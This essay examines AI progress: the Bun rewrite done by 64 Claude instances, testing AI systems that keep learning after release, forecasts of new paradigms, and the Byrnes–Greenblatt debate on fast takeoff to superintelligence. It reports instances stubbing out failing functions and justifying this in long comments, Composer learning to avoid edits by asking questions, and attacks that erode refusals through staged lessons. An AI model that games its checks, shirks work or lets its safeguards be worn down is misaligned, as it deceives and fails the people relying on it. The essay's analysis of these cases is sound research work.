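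None of the code worked at first. After one major reorganization, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's software divided among 64 instances. Bun's own tests came next, and within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that the rewrite cost roughly $165,000 and that the new version fixes 128 bugs. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

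Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source. But the result is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

Sixty-four instances working for 11 days did about 700 days of work, or nearly two years' work for a single instance. No instance had to learn Bun as an engineer would over two years, because Sumner had divided the job into pieces that a newcomer with good notes could do. Dividing work like this is an important way around the lack of continual learning, and it probably works for more jobs than skeptics expected.

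Sumner did much of the learning himself, and written instructions passed it on to every instance. Early on, instances sharing a copy of the code ran commands that interfered with each other's work. Later, some instances got rid of compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty placeholders, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner noticed both problems and had Claude change the instructions. In the second case, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behavior stopped within hours.

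The project also had an unusually good way to check the answers. Willison considers it crucial that Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could check both versions. The old program served as a complete description of what the new one had to do. Patel calls such work "grindable," meaning that many copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical conditions and see what works. He suggests that models have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding partly because website tasks are less grindable. An agent can easily check whether an Amazon order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept practicing on its checkout page.

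The eight-hour software tasks in METR's tests have a similar limitation. A skilled person can finish one on the first day of a job, so the tasks don't measure whether a model would be any better at the job in its sixth month.

A more informative experiment would have the same agents carry out ten similar ports in a row, with only their notes carried over from one to the next. If the tenth port needed much less human supervision than the first, the notes would be providing much of what people mean by learning on the job. If the agents kept making the same kinds of mistakes, Patel's case would look stronger.

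### Testing a system that keeps changing

A system that did improve with each port would be harder to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's answer to a request x as a draw from p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state, including its conversation history, memories and weights. In a frozen system without memory, z is the same for everyone, so a test before release applies to every user. Once z depends on experience, two copies of the same product can behave differently, and both may differ from the version testers examined.

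This can happen without bad intent. One of their hypothetical examples is a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy. An attacker could also steer the learning, perhaps through a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons that gradually weaken the system's refusals. Their evidence that training can have such side effects comes mostly from ordinary fine-tuning. In one case, rewarding a "nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often.

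Composer is an example of drift after release. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues say that the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor tests each version before release, but it caught this problem through monitoring.

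Cursor has only one current version at a time, and updating it every five hours produces about five new versions to test each day. If 100,000 companies each had a copy that updated daily, there would be 100,000 new versions to test each day. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every update infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. They propose letting copies learn from long simulated histories before release, pausing the learning at intervals to test them, and using the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change.

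Such predictions might not reach very far ahead. Suppose two copies start out almost identical, and the difference between them grows by 10% each session. A difference of 0.001 on some scale reaches 1 after about 73 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 24 sessions. The simulated histories could also miss a rare sequence of events that leads to a lasting change in behavior, so no number of good histories can rule out a danger, though a single bad one is enough to prove it exists.

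Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common these problems will be in practice. Filters on a system's output should catch obvious harms, but they may miss new abilities that their designers didn't anticipate. The type of memory also matters, because people can read a note file and delete a bad entry, which is much harder to do with a change spread across billions of weights.

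Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, so that its behavior doesn't become too hard to predict, or pausing or reversing its learning when a monitor detects trouble. Both remedies would make the system safer but less useful. For example, if a company restored its video-editing agent to last month's weights, the agent would lose whatever it had learned about the client since then.

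## What the history of technology says about new paradigms

If add-ons and modest changes in training never let models learn a job as people do, general AI may need a new paradigm. History offers some evidence on how long one might take to arrive and how often new methods bring abrupt gains. These are separate questions, since a new paradigm could appear next year and take a decade to overtake language models, or appear in 2050 and overtake them within a month.

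### Alexander's estimate of the wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm is a poor reason to think general AI is far away. He lists the main advances that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He then considers how far back in this sequence general AI would diverge from today's models. LeCun would keep deep learning and drop language models, so he is waiting for an advance about as big as the language model. Someone who also wanted to replace deep learning would be waiting for a bigger one.

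To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will probably go on for about as long as it already has. If the last advance of a given size is a years old, the chance of waiting more than t further years for its equal is

P(wait > t) = a/(a + t).

Language models were nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an advance as big is nine years, since 9/(9 + 9) is one half. The 25th percentile is three years, since the chance of a longer wait is 9/(9 + 3), or three quarters. For deep learning, which was 16 years old, the median is 16 years and the 25th percentile a little over five. On this reasoning, if general AI needs another advance, there is a one-in-four chance of getting it by about 2029 if it must be as big as language models, or by about 2031 if it must be as big as deep learning. The formula also leaves a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years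 for an advance as big as language models.

Alexander defends the rule in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with the example of a geyser. A passer-by who reads on a sign that it last erupted 100,000 years ago should not expect an eruption in the next hour, because that would mean having arrived at an extremely unusual moment. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the same kind of argument about everything from Broadway plays to the human species. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that the argument stops working once the age is known, as it is to anyone who has read the sign, because the forecast then depends on how long such things usually last.

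Ord (2023) gives the formula a better foundation in *The Lindy Effect*. Suppose a breakthrough has the same chance k of arriving in any short period, but nobody knows k, and every value from zero to some maximum K seems equally likely. For a given k, the chance that nothing arrives in t years is e^(−kt). Averaged over all values of k, that chance is (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt), which is close to 1/(Kt) when t is long. Dividing the value at a + t years by the value at a years gives a/(a + t). Each year without a breakthrough is evidence that k is low, even though the breakthrough isn't getting any harder in this model. So if nothing had come by 2029, the 25th percentile would be four years away instead of three.

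Caves would use Gott's rule only where there is no identifiable time scale. His example of the Chicago White Sox shows how much a base rate can matter. In 1996, the team had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while treating them as an average major-league club gave 26%. They won in 2005, though one win proves little.

Alexander's list provides a rough base rate for AI. It includes two advances since 1967 that were at least as big as language models, or one every 30 years, which implies about a 10% chance of another within three years. If the count starts in 2010, there are two in 16 years and the chance is 31%. His estimate of 25% lies between these figures, and the history is too short to show which is more accurate.

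### How far the estimate moves

The table applies the formula under different assumptions. All the rows from the fourth on use the nine-year age of language models.

| Assumption | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| An advance as big as language models (2017) | 3 years | 9 years |
| As big as deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years |
| As big as multi-layer networks (1967) | 20 years | 59 years |
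| Two advances needed, sought in parallel | 9 years | 22 years |
| Either of two advances would do | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Yearly chance rises in proportion to time since 2017 | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |
| Yearly chance falls with the square root of that time | 7 years | 27 years |

The estimate depends heavily on the reference event, and choosing that event is mostly a judgment about how radical the new paradigm has to be. In 2018, one year after the transformer, the formula would have given an 89% chance of an equal advance by 2026, and Alexander's list doesn't include one. This is only one failed forecast, but it is a reason not to rely on the formula when the last advance is recent.

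An advance as big as the language model might also not be the one general AI needs. For example, researchers could find a far better way to generate video and still not know how to make a model learn on the job. If the next big advance had an even chance of being the right one, the three-year probability would fall from 25% to a little over 12%.

Alexander considers the objection that researchers have already found the easy ideas. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon help with the research, so he thinks the formula, if anything, overstates the wait.

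Ord's method also works if the chance of an advance changes over time. If the chance grows in proportion to the time since the last advance, the formula becomes (a/(a + t))² and the 25th percentile falls to 1.4 years. If it shrinks with the square root of that time, so that after nine years it is a third of what it was after one, the exponent is ½ and the 25th percentile rises to seven years. Exponential growth would remove the long tail of waiting times. If the chance doubled every five years, the probability of waiting more than about 14 years would be 10%.

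The growth in the number of researchers supports Alexander's estimate less than it seems to, because most of the new researchers work on language models. Alexander himself says that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works, and he expects a new paradigm to start where the old one stops. If he is right, research on new paradigms may have grown much more slowly than the field, and that is the research that matters for his estimate.

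The number of missing ideas matters at least as much. Hassabis has allowed that one or two big ideas may be missing. If there are two, each as big as the language model, and different groups look for them independently, the chance of having both within t years is (t/(a + t))². That chance is about 6% at three years and reaches 25% only at nine. If progress on one idea helps with the other, the chance reaches 25% somewhere between three and nine years. But LeCun and Silver are pursuing rival approaches, and if either would be enough, the wait is shorter than for one alone.

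All these figures are for the time until the invention, not until general AI. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and adding the same delay would turn three years into eight. Alexander replies that most of those five years went into scaling up, which companies have now done. That is plausible for a method that runs well on existing chips and learns from existing data, but the scaling already done would not help much with a world model that needed millions of hours of new recordings.

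Steven Byrnes (2025), who also expects a new paradigm, guesses "probably 5 to 25 years" in *Foom & Doom 1*. He doubts that it will take less than five because of where he thinks the research stands. Alexander's formula, which uses only a date, gives a 36% chance of less than five years and a 26% chance of more than 25. A forecaster who knows the research well should probably have a narrower range than that, but Byrnes doesn't claim much confidence in his numbers either.

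### How often progress jumps

The best evidence on how suddenly technologies improve comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers looked for technologies that might have improved suddenly, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others, some of whom responded to a bounty. They then found measures of progress with enough historical data, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic or the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day.

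The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than ten years as discontinuities, called those over 100 years large, and called a discontinuity robust if they judged that it clearly broke with a well-established trend.

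AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities in 20 of them. Many were in data so noisy that they may mean little. Only ten events caused discontinuities that were both large and robust, and 12 of the trends had at least one of these. Because the researchers looked for cases of sudden progress, AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar technologies.

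On average, 14% of the total progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps. This is probably the most useful figure for AI. If general AI is simply some point on a scale of capability, and AI resembles the average trend in the study, developers have about a 14% chance of passing that point in such a jump.

Jumps were much more common in measures of a product's secondary features than in measures of how well it did its main job. The sixteen trends of the first kind, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. The six trends of the second kind had two, neither of them large. General AI is closer to the second kind, which suggests a figure below 14%, although six trends is a small sample.

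Whether a technology appears to make a sudden jump can depend on the measure. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in energy per pound of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was over 2,000 years ahead of the trend in speed for short messages, but it transmitted so slowly that a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words, according to Grace (2020), who led the AI Impacts study.

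The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a better model for a missing ingredient. Airplanes had been improving for 16 years before one could fly the whole way, and the record speed for the crossing then rose about fourfold at once. People could have anticipated this jump by following the progress of airplanes, but not from the Atlantic record alone. Continual learning could also improve gradually and then have a sudden effect if models had to retain skills for months before an employer would trust them with a job.

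A new method can also raise the rate of progress without an obvious leap. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. Grace noticed sharp changes in the growth rate of 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that a jump in AI would often be followed by faster progress.

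The study includes two measures of AI, and neither had a discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012. The AlexNet result is some evidence that even a new paradigm can arrive without a big jump in performance. But the comparison used only the two previous years of the contest, which is very little data to establish a trend.

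Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. If a measure of AI doubled every year, it would have to rise about a thousandfold at once to count as a ten-year discontinuity. A hundredfold jump would equal less than seven years of progress and would not count, though almost anyone who lived through it would call it sudden. The study is therefore good evidence that technologies seldom make centuries of progress at once, but much weaker evidence against a jump large enough to matter in AI.

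### Simple ideas that people found late

Byrnes's critics say that if a much better paradigm existed, somebody would have found it by now. He concedes that technologies that could make enormous profits rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. But he offers a few exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

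The suitcase is the weakest comparison. Wheels and suitcases both existed long before wheeled suitcases sold widely, but no industry was spending billions to make luggage easier to move. The torpedo bat, which has its thickest part closer to the hitter's hands, is a little better. Professional teams have plenty of money and strong reasons to look for any advantage, yet they overlooked a simple change of shape. But the change gave hitters a modest advantage at most, and a small gain is easy to miss in a game with so much random variation.

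Bitcoin is more like what Byrnes has in mind, since it combined mostly familiar techniques in a way that later proved extremely valuable. But fairly few people had been working on digital cash. Bitcoin was also worth almost nothing at first and took years to spread, so this late discovery had no sudden effect.

Nuclear chain reactions had a sudden effect, but they probably didn't come late. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States had a bomb by 1945. Byrnes acknowledges that chain reactions had to wait for advances in nuclear physics, but says AI may be waiting for some piece of understanding too. That is possible, but governments spent heavily on the bomb after physicists had the main idea, whereas AI companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars without finding the one Byrnes expects.

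How much this spending counts against Byrnes's argument depends on where it went. Most of it went to chips and data centers for language models rather than to the search for alternatives. Byrnes thinks the next paradigm will come from people testing small models and publishing the results, and that work gets far less money. AI as a whole is one of the most heavily funded fields in history, but the part that matters for his argument may be funded more like digital cash was in 2008.

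He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, which stayed unsolved despite a $1 million prize. He wrote in 2025 that billions of dollars might have solved it, "but not necessarily." If the recent proof stands, a heavily funded technology has solved a problem that generations of talented people could not, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI will help find the next paradigm. But mathematicians knew exactly what they were trying to prove, while researchers looking for a new paradigm don't agree on what is missing.

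## The case that the missing ingredient would bring a sudden jump

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to arrive with very little warning, whenever it comes. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a small group taking two years or less to turn an obscure line of research into superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to reach superintelligence smoothly. His scenario needs all five links between a missing ingredient and a sudden jump, so it is a good test of whether they can all hold at once.

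### The brain as an existence proof

People can start a company and build it into a large business without outside help. Language models can do parts of this, but people still have to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. Since brains can do the whole job, Byrnes reasons, some algorithm can. His argument that this algorithm is fairly simple goes roughly as follows:

1. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of neurons.
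2. It is more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns from experience.
3. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which is rather small.
4. That one design, nearly unchanged since people lived on the African savanna, went on to invent farming, science and rockets.
5. So a fairly simple and extremely general learning algorithm exists. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do, and their simulations are still toys, so nobody has found it yet.

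The third step doesn't show that intelligence depends on a single important idea. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and even a small part of that could describe many separate mechanisms in the brain. One reader suggested that the brain might depend on 20 innovations, each hard to discover. Byrnes replies that much of the brain's complexity has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the part that specifies which muscles to contract in order to vomit. That is true, but the rest could still involve more than one important idea.

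The second step is also disputed. A reader who has modeled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models are more likely to be missing a counterpart to the structures beneath it. If he is right, general AI would look like a language model with additions, not a new paradigm.

Another critic points out that a child raised without other people never becomes a scientist, so the algorithm may be worth little without years of teaching. Byrnes answers with Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without having been exposed to a grammatical language. This is good evidence that brains do more than copy. Even so, humanity took many thousands of years to get from language to rockets. The brain proves that a very general learning algorithm is possible, but not that such an algorithm rests on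 a single insight or would produce results quickly.

### Why it might look useless until late

A language model becomes useful early because it easily acquires human knowledge by imitation. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to build up its abilities from nothing, as AlphaZero did. It could learn from people, but only by understanding them, just as a person who doesn't follow a remark says "huh?" instead of simply starting to repeat it.

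He concludes that most of the work will come before the results impress anyone. Because language models are already widespread, a new kind of AI will get little attention or money until it does valuable things they can't. But he thinks anything that would keep it from becoming superintelligent would also keep it from reaching that point. Once it can reach human understanding on its own, a little more research and training should take it further. Its developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster or make many copies.

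In an interview in February 2026, Byrnes compared today's models to airplanes and the next paradigm to rockets. Inventing a heat-resistant tile is progress toward a rocket, but the tile doesn't improve airplanes and has no other use. He worries that people dismiss research on new paradigms because it doesn't improve language models.

Go is a weaker precedent for a sudden jump than AlphaZero's success suggests. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, notes that Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, with help from human heuristics and imitation. Byrnes replies that language models are like the older Go programs, and the next paradigm is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt answers that this comparison implies a world where language models already do a substantial share of human work, and where the new paradigm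 needs a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best people. That scenario is very different from one in which a few researchers produce the jump in a basement.

When a new paradigm becomes impressive also depends on what existing systems can do. Suppose the new system improves steadily from the level of a child to that of a professor. If the best language model reasons like a ten-year-old, the new system still has to improve a great deal after it first attracts attention. If language models already match most graduate students, the new system is close to professor level by the time it does anything they can't. Better language models therefore make Byrnes's short interval more plausible, but they also make the jump smaller, because the world is already more capable when it happens.

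### Thirty person-years and one graphics card

Byrnes guesses that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, getting to superintelligence will take "maybe 0–30 person-years" of research. He also guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take between zero and two years of calendar time. Zero is possible because a single training run could pass both thresholds in the same week.

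The resulting system might be unable to answer questions about a subject missing from its training until it had spent a day reading and experimenting. Byrnes thinks it would learn as much in that day as a person would in months or years.

Byrnes also guesses that a system with human-level ability and speed could run on something like one consumer gaming card, and that developers could train it from scratch on similar hardware. He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. He cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². Ten chips could do that in 23 days at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. This is consistent with his expectation that researchers will use about ten such chips and finish in a couple of weeks. At a 2025 computing price given in another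 comment, the run would cost about $13,000.

The estimate is consistent but could still be wrong. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Storing one byte for each would take 100,000 to one million gigabytes, while a high-end gaming card holds about 32. Byrnes's guess therefore requires an algorithm that does the brain's work with thousands of times fewer stored numbers. He bases this guess on his own opinions about what the brain computes, which he defends in other essays.

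The forum post *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) raises a related doubt, that a new architecture could need far less data and still be enormous. People learn from much less data than language models do, but the post's author knows of no evidence that brains need fewer parameters for similar performance. The post estimates that limiting data centers to about one gigawatt would allow models of around 100 trillion parameters. If a new design had to be that large before it worked, only a few organizations could build it.

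### Two ways to get a fast takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a ratio in 2014 that helps to separate Byrnes's scenario from the better-known one in which AI improves itself:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff can be fast because the effort is enormous or because the system is easy to improve.

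*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, takes the first route. Its summary, which Manuel reproduces, predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Byrnes says that in this scenario AI gets steadily harder to improve, but progress speeds up anyway because AI systems do so much of the research. He says the scenario involves millions of person-years of research between the first impressive systems and superintelligence.

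If that gap took three million person-years to cross, 1,000 researchers would need 3,000 years. To cross it in one year, AI systems would have to do the work of three million researchers. If it took 30 person-years, 15 people could cross it in two years without help from AI. Byrnes therefore expects a sharp takeoff even without self-improvement, which in his view would only shorten the last part.

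People should be able to notice the first route in advance, because AI would be doing a growing share of the leading companies' research. Anthropic's warning to investors about AI-driven progress might be an early sign of that route, but it isn't evidence for Byrnes's route, in which little changes outwardly until the end.

The two routes could also combine. If language models found the new paradigm, an enormous research effort would already be under way when the difficulty fell. In 2025 Byrnes predicted that language models would only ever be helpful research tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch. That prediction already looks too dismissive if the reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis stands. He adds that he may not care who makes the discovery, because he mainly worries about what comes after it.

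Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast-takeoff view, has historically put more emphasis on AI improving itself. Byrnes traces this to Yudkowsky's belief that human brains are very inefficient and human institutions even more so, so AI would be far better than people at AI research. Byrnes argues that this misses the critical step, because an AI that good at research must already have competence that carries over to every other field.

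Yudkowsky doesn't necessarily expect a new paradigm before superintelligence. In a TED talk, he guessed that superintelligence was "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away. If the number is zero, no ingredient is missing, and takeoff could still be fast. His confidence in a fast takeoff is therefore weak support for the claim that a missing ingredient would cause one.

Yudkowsky also disputes how his opponents describe the disagreement. Christiano wrote in an essay that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. In his reply, Yudkowsky (2021) called this description disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come at a later date. It comes "sooner" only relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, and estimates of that date depend on how one thinks intelligence scales.

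For example, one forecaster might expect AI to transform the economy in 2035 and superintelligence to arrive in 2040. Another might expect little change until superintelligence arrives in 2032. The second forecaster expects upheaval to begin three years earlier, but the first expects five years of it before superintelligence. Yudkowsky is right that the slogan can mislead people about dates, but the second forecast still gives them less warning of superintelligence.

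### Data centers waiting for a better method

Compute overhang could make a jump larger, whichever route led to it. The developers of a better method could use the data centers that companies have already built for language models to train a bigger version, test many variations in parallel or run many copies.

Suppose a company owns 500,000 suitable chips, and each can run one AI researcher at human speed. If 30 person-years of work remained and could be divided perfectly, the copies would finish in about half an hour. A million person-years would take them two years. So even if Byrnes greatly underestimates the remaining research, the overhang could keep takeoff short once the system reached human level. The overhang helps much less before then, because people still have to do the thinking. Real research would also take longer than this calculation implies, because many experiments depend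 on earlier results and need chips of their own.

A similar argument applies to knowledge. Language models already contain more knowledge than any person and work much faster. If the missing ingredient could be added to an existing model, the first complete system might have these advantages immediately. This version of the argument doesn't require a new paradigm, but it does require the ingredient to work well with the existing model from the start.

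Byrnes's small group would not own the data centers, so it would have to rent chips, sell the method or publish it, and each of these would alert other people. That warning might not give the world much time. He thinks takeoff would be even sharper if others learned the method, because tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford to train such a system. The only realistic way he sees to slow takeoff deliberately is for a single group to keep the algorithm secret and use its lead for safety testing. He expects that to gain months at best.

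The overhang also shrinks if the new method needs huge models or different hardware. Chip designers have probably tailored recent processors to transformers, and a brain-like algorithm might run poorly on them. The longer the discovery takes, the more chips will be available to run the new method, but cheaper computing also lets more people look for it. According to a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, a human brain does very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and the price of that much computing should fall from about $200,000 to $30,000 in five years.

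### Whether weaker versions would come first

Greenblatt's main reply is that somebody will build a worse version of the new paradigm before the complete version. Its developers won't yet know the most efficient way to do what the brain does, and they may combine it with language models. He expects the new paradigm to work first at a very large scale. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a large cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

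The price of computing makes this plausible. If an early version needed 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime, training it would have cost about $200 million in 2025. The largest companies could afford that, but they would need a reason to spend it. OpenAI scaled up its early language models because the small ones were already improving predictably. A brain-like method that showed a similar trend in small experiments would probably attract funding, and the world would have some warning. If the method did nothing interesting until it was nearly complete, as Byrnes expects, nobody would pay for a large training run.

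Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea takes little time to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to develop it. This is a strong reply because it gives a reason to doubt a sudden jump even if the missing ingredient is simple.

Greenblatt suggests mixing the new method with imitation. Byrnes compares this to installing a module in Alice's brain that makes her say whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation, which he thinks would hinder her understanding. Greenblatt replies that developers needn't copy the brain so faithfully and only have to find some way to use human data, which should get useful results from an early version. Greenblatt seems more likely to be right, since AI companies have a strong incentive to try every such combination and need only one to work. But the combination would give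 no sign that a new paradigm was coming unless it also beat language models.

Evolution is another reason to expect useful weaker versions. One critic argues that natural selection works by small changes that each have to help. If the brain uses 20 innovations, then animals with only some of them must have benefited from them. An AI with only some of them might be very expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled person.

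Somebody who copies a finished design may still find the pieces in a different order. A second reader gives the example of a steam engine. Inventors developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but a person who took a modern one apart and copied it piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. This answers the critic if researchers reverse-engineer the brain, but it is less convincing if they develop the new paradigm by trial and error, as they did most of today's methods.

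Rival architectures raise a different doubt. RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba process text quite differently from transformers, but one reader comments that they match transformers without substantially exceeding them. The reader concludes that all of them share a bottleneck, and that most gains come from scale. Behrouz and colleagues' comparison of eight architectures fits this pattern, since neighboring scores were never far apart.

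The reply is that these designs may all be limited by the approach they share. They all learn to predict text by gradually adjusting their weights and then stop learning, so their similar performance is little evidence of how a system that learns in another way would perform. It is still a reason not to expect a large jump from another change of architecture within the same approach.

Finally, a reader who also studied models of the cortex hopes that new systems will "learn badly before they learn well." People tend to take a danger seriously once they can see it, and watching a machine slowly teach itself might be enough to convince them. Byrnes answers that brain-like algorithms have been learning badly for decades, in small experiments that almost nobody notices. He thinks people would start to notice only when the research is nearly finished.

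Byrnes allows that an early version might earn money in robotics. This exception matters because a robot that learned to work in a new warehouse in a week would be useful and easy to notice. Robots that use V-JEPA 2 are already learning in public view, though poorly. V-JEPA 2 is based on LeCun's design, which may not be the paradigm Byrnes has in mind.

### Naming the bottleneck

Christiano's general case for gradual progress suggests a further objection, which Byrnes states himself. If speed, scale and copying are easy ways to make an AI more capable, developers will use them before it reaches human level, to make up for whatever it still lacks.

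Byrnes accepts that this could be true of any one advantage but not of all of them. He argues that slow progress would require a bottleneck that lets the new paradigm do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He asks his critics to name such a bottleneck and says he can't think of one. He adds that if developers did get stuck, they could look for the brain's solution in 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would finally make sense once somebody understood the basic design.

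Greenblatt says the first useful version might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, and he thinks closing that efficiency gap would take a while. Using AlphaZero, he also estimates that going from a skilled player to well beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. In other fields, he expects smaller returns when AI is matching top humans, with each tenfold increase in computing adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 38,000 times as much computing.

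How long this takes depends mostly on how many chips the method needs to reach the skilled-human level. The table compares a method that needs ten with one that needs a company's entire stock of 500,000. It assumes that the algorithm doesn't improve in the meantime and that available computing grows tenfold every two years.

| Extra computing needed | Starting on 10 chips | Starting on 500,000 chips |
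|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 300 chips, available at once | About 3 years |
| 300 times | 3,000 chips, available at once | About 5 years |
| 38,000 times | 380,000 chips, available at once | About 9 years |

If Byrnes is right about the hardware, the overhang is large enough for even Greenblatt's slowest case. If the first good version needs a whole data center, the same progress takes years unless the algorithm improves quickly. The argument for a sudden takeoff therefore depends most on Byrnes's guess that a gaming card would be enough, which is also the claim he supports least.

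In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes disputes the common claim that algorithms make training language models three or four times more efficient each year. He thinks that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and some work on long contexts, have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes most of the other gains to better data and to fitting the software to the hardware.

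One of his examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests at about 1/600 of the training cost. He estimates that cheaper hardware contributed roughly a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5 and engineering 2.5. He infers that researchers who find a good method get close to its limits quickly. He expects this to happen even faster with a brain-like method, which would depend much less on data and be cheap to test.

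This evidence can also support the opposite conclusion. The learning algorithms and engineering in his breakdown account for a 12.5-fold gain in seven years. If the next paradigm began with Greenblatt's thousandfold inefficiency, removing it at the same pace would take 19 years. Slow improvement after a breakthrough suggests a sudden takeoff only if the first working version is already close to the limit. Byrnes acknowledges that the comparison isn't strong evidence either way, and that he has no experience training language models.

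Progress could also slow after AI reaches human level. One reader observes that a few modern people living among chimpanzees could not have built modern society quickly, because humanity needed a huge number of minds and a very long time to accumulate its knowledge. A million fast copies of an AI could accumulate knowledge much faster, but they would still have to wait for some experiments. The wait would be short in mathematics and much longer in medicine, where a new drug can take years to show its effects.

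Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. That is more extreme than Byrnes's central estimate of up to two years. Greenblatt thinks a less extreme jump is more likely. He puts the chance of a change of paradigm or a burst of algorithmic progress worth at least two years of ordinary progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% before extremely capable superintelligence. He thinks people who work on AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

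### What Byrnes changed in 2026

Byrnes's view of takeoff has hardly changed. In the February interview, he still expected the new paradigm to go from obscurity to superintelligence in "a year or two years or less than a year," mostly without self-improvement. In July he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* citing his analysis of algorithmic progress as a reason to reject the idea of a long series of small gains.

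He used to say language models would plateau, but now thinks that is the wrong word, since chess engines also keep improving without becoming general. He also said he would probably have been surprised by how much language models can do. He still doubts that they can keep building new concepts on top of new concepts for years.

This concession weakens the original scenario's assumption that superintelligence appears in a world much like that of 2025. The world has already changed, since language models can now rewrite a large program in 11 days, and it will probably change further before a new paradigm arrives. By then, people may be better prepared because they have more experience with powerful AI, but there will also be more chips for the new method to use.

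The growth of the language-model industry is some evidence against the older version of the fast-takeoff view. Greenblatt notes that Yudkowsky expected AI to have little economic effect before the jump, whereas gradualists expected massive investment. He thinks the investment should shift the odds by about two to one, which would lower someone's confidence in the older view from 90% to about 82%. The same evidence is weaker against Byrnes's view, because he expects language models to be valuable and thinks the dangerous system will come from something other than language models.

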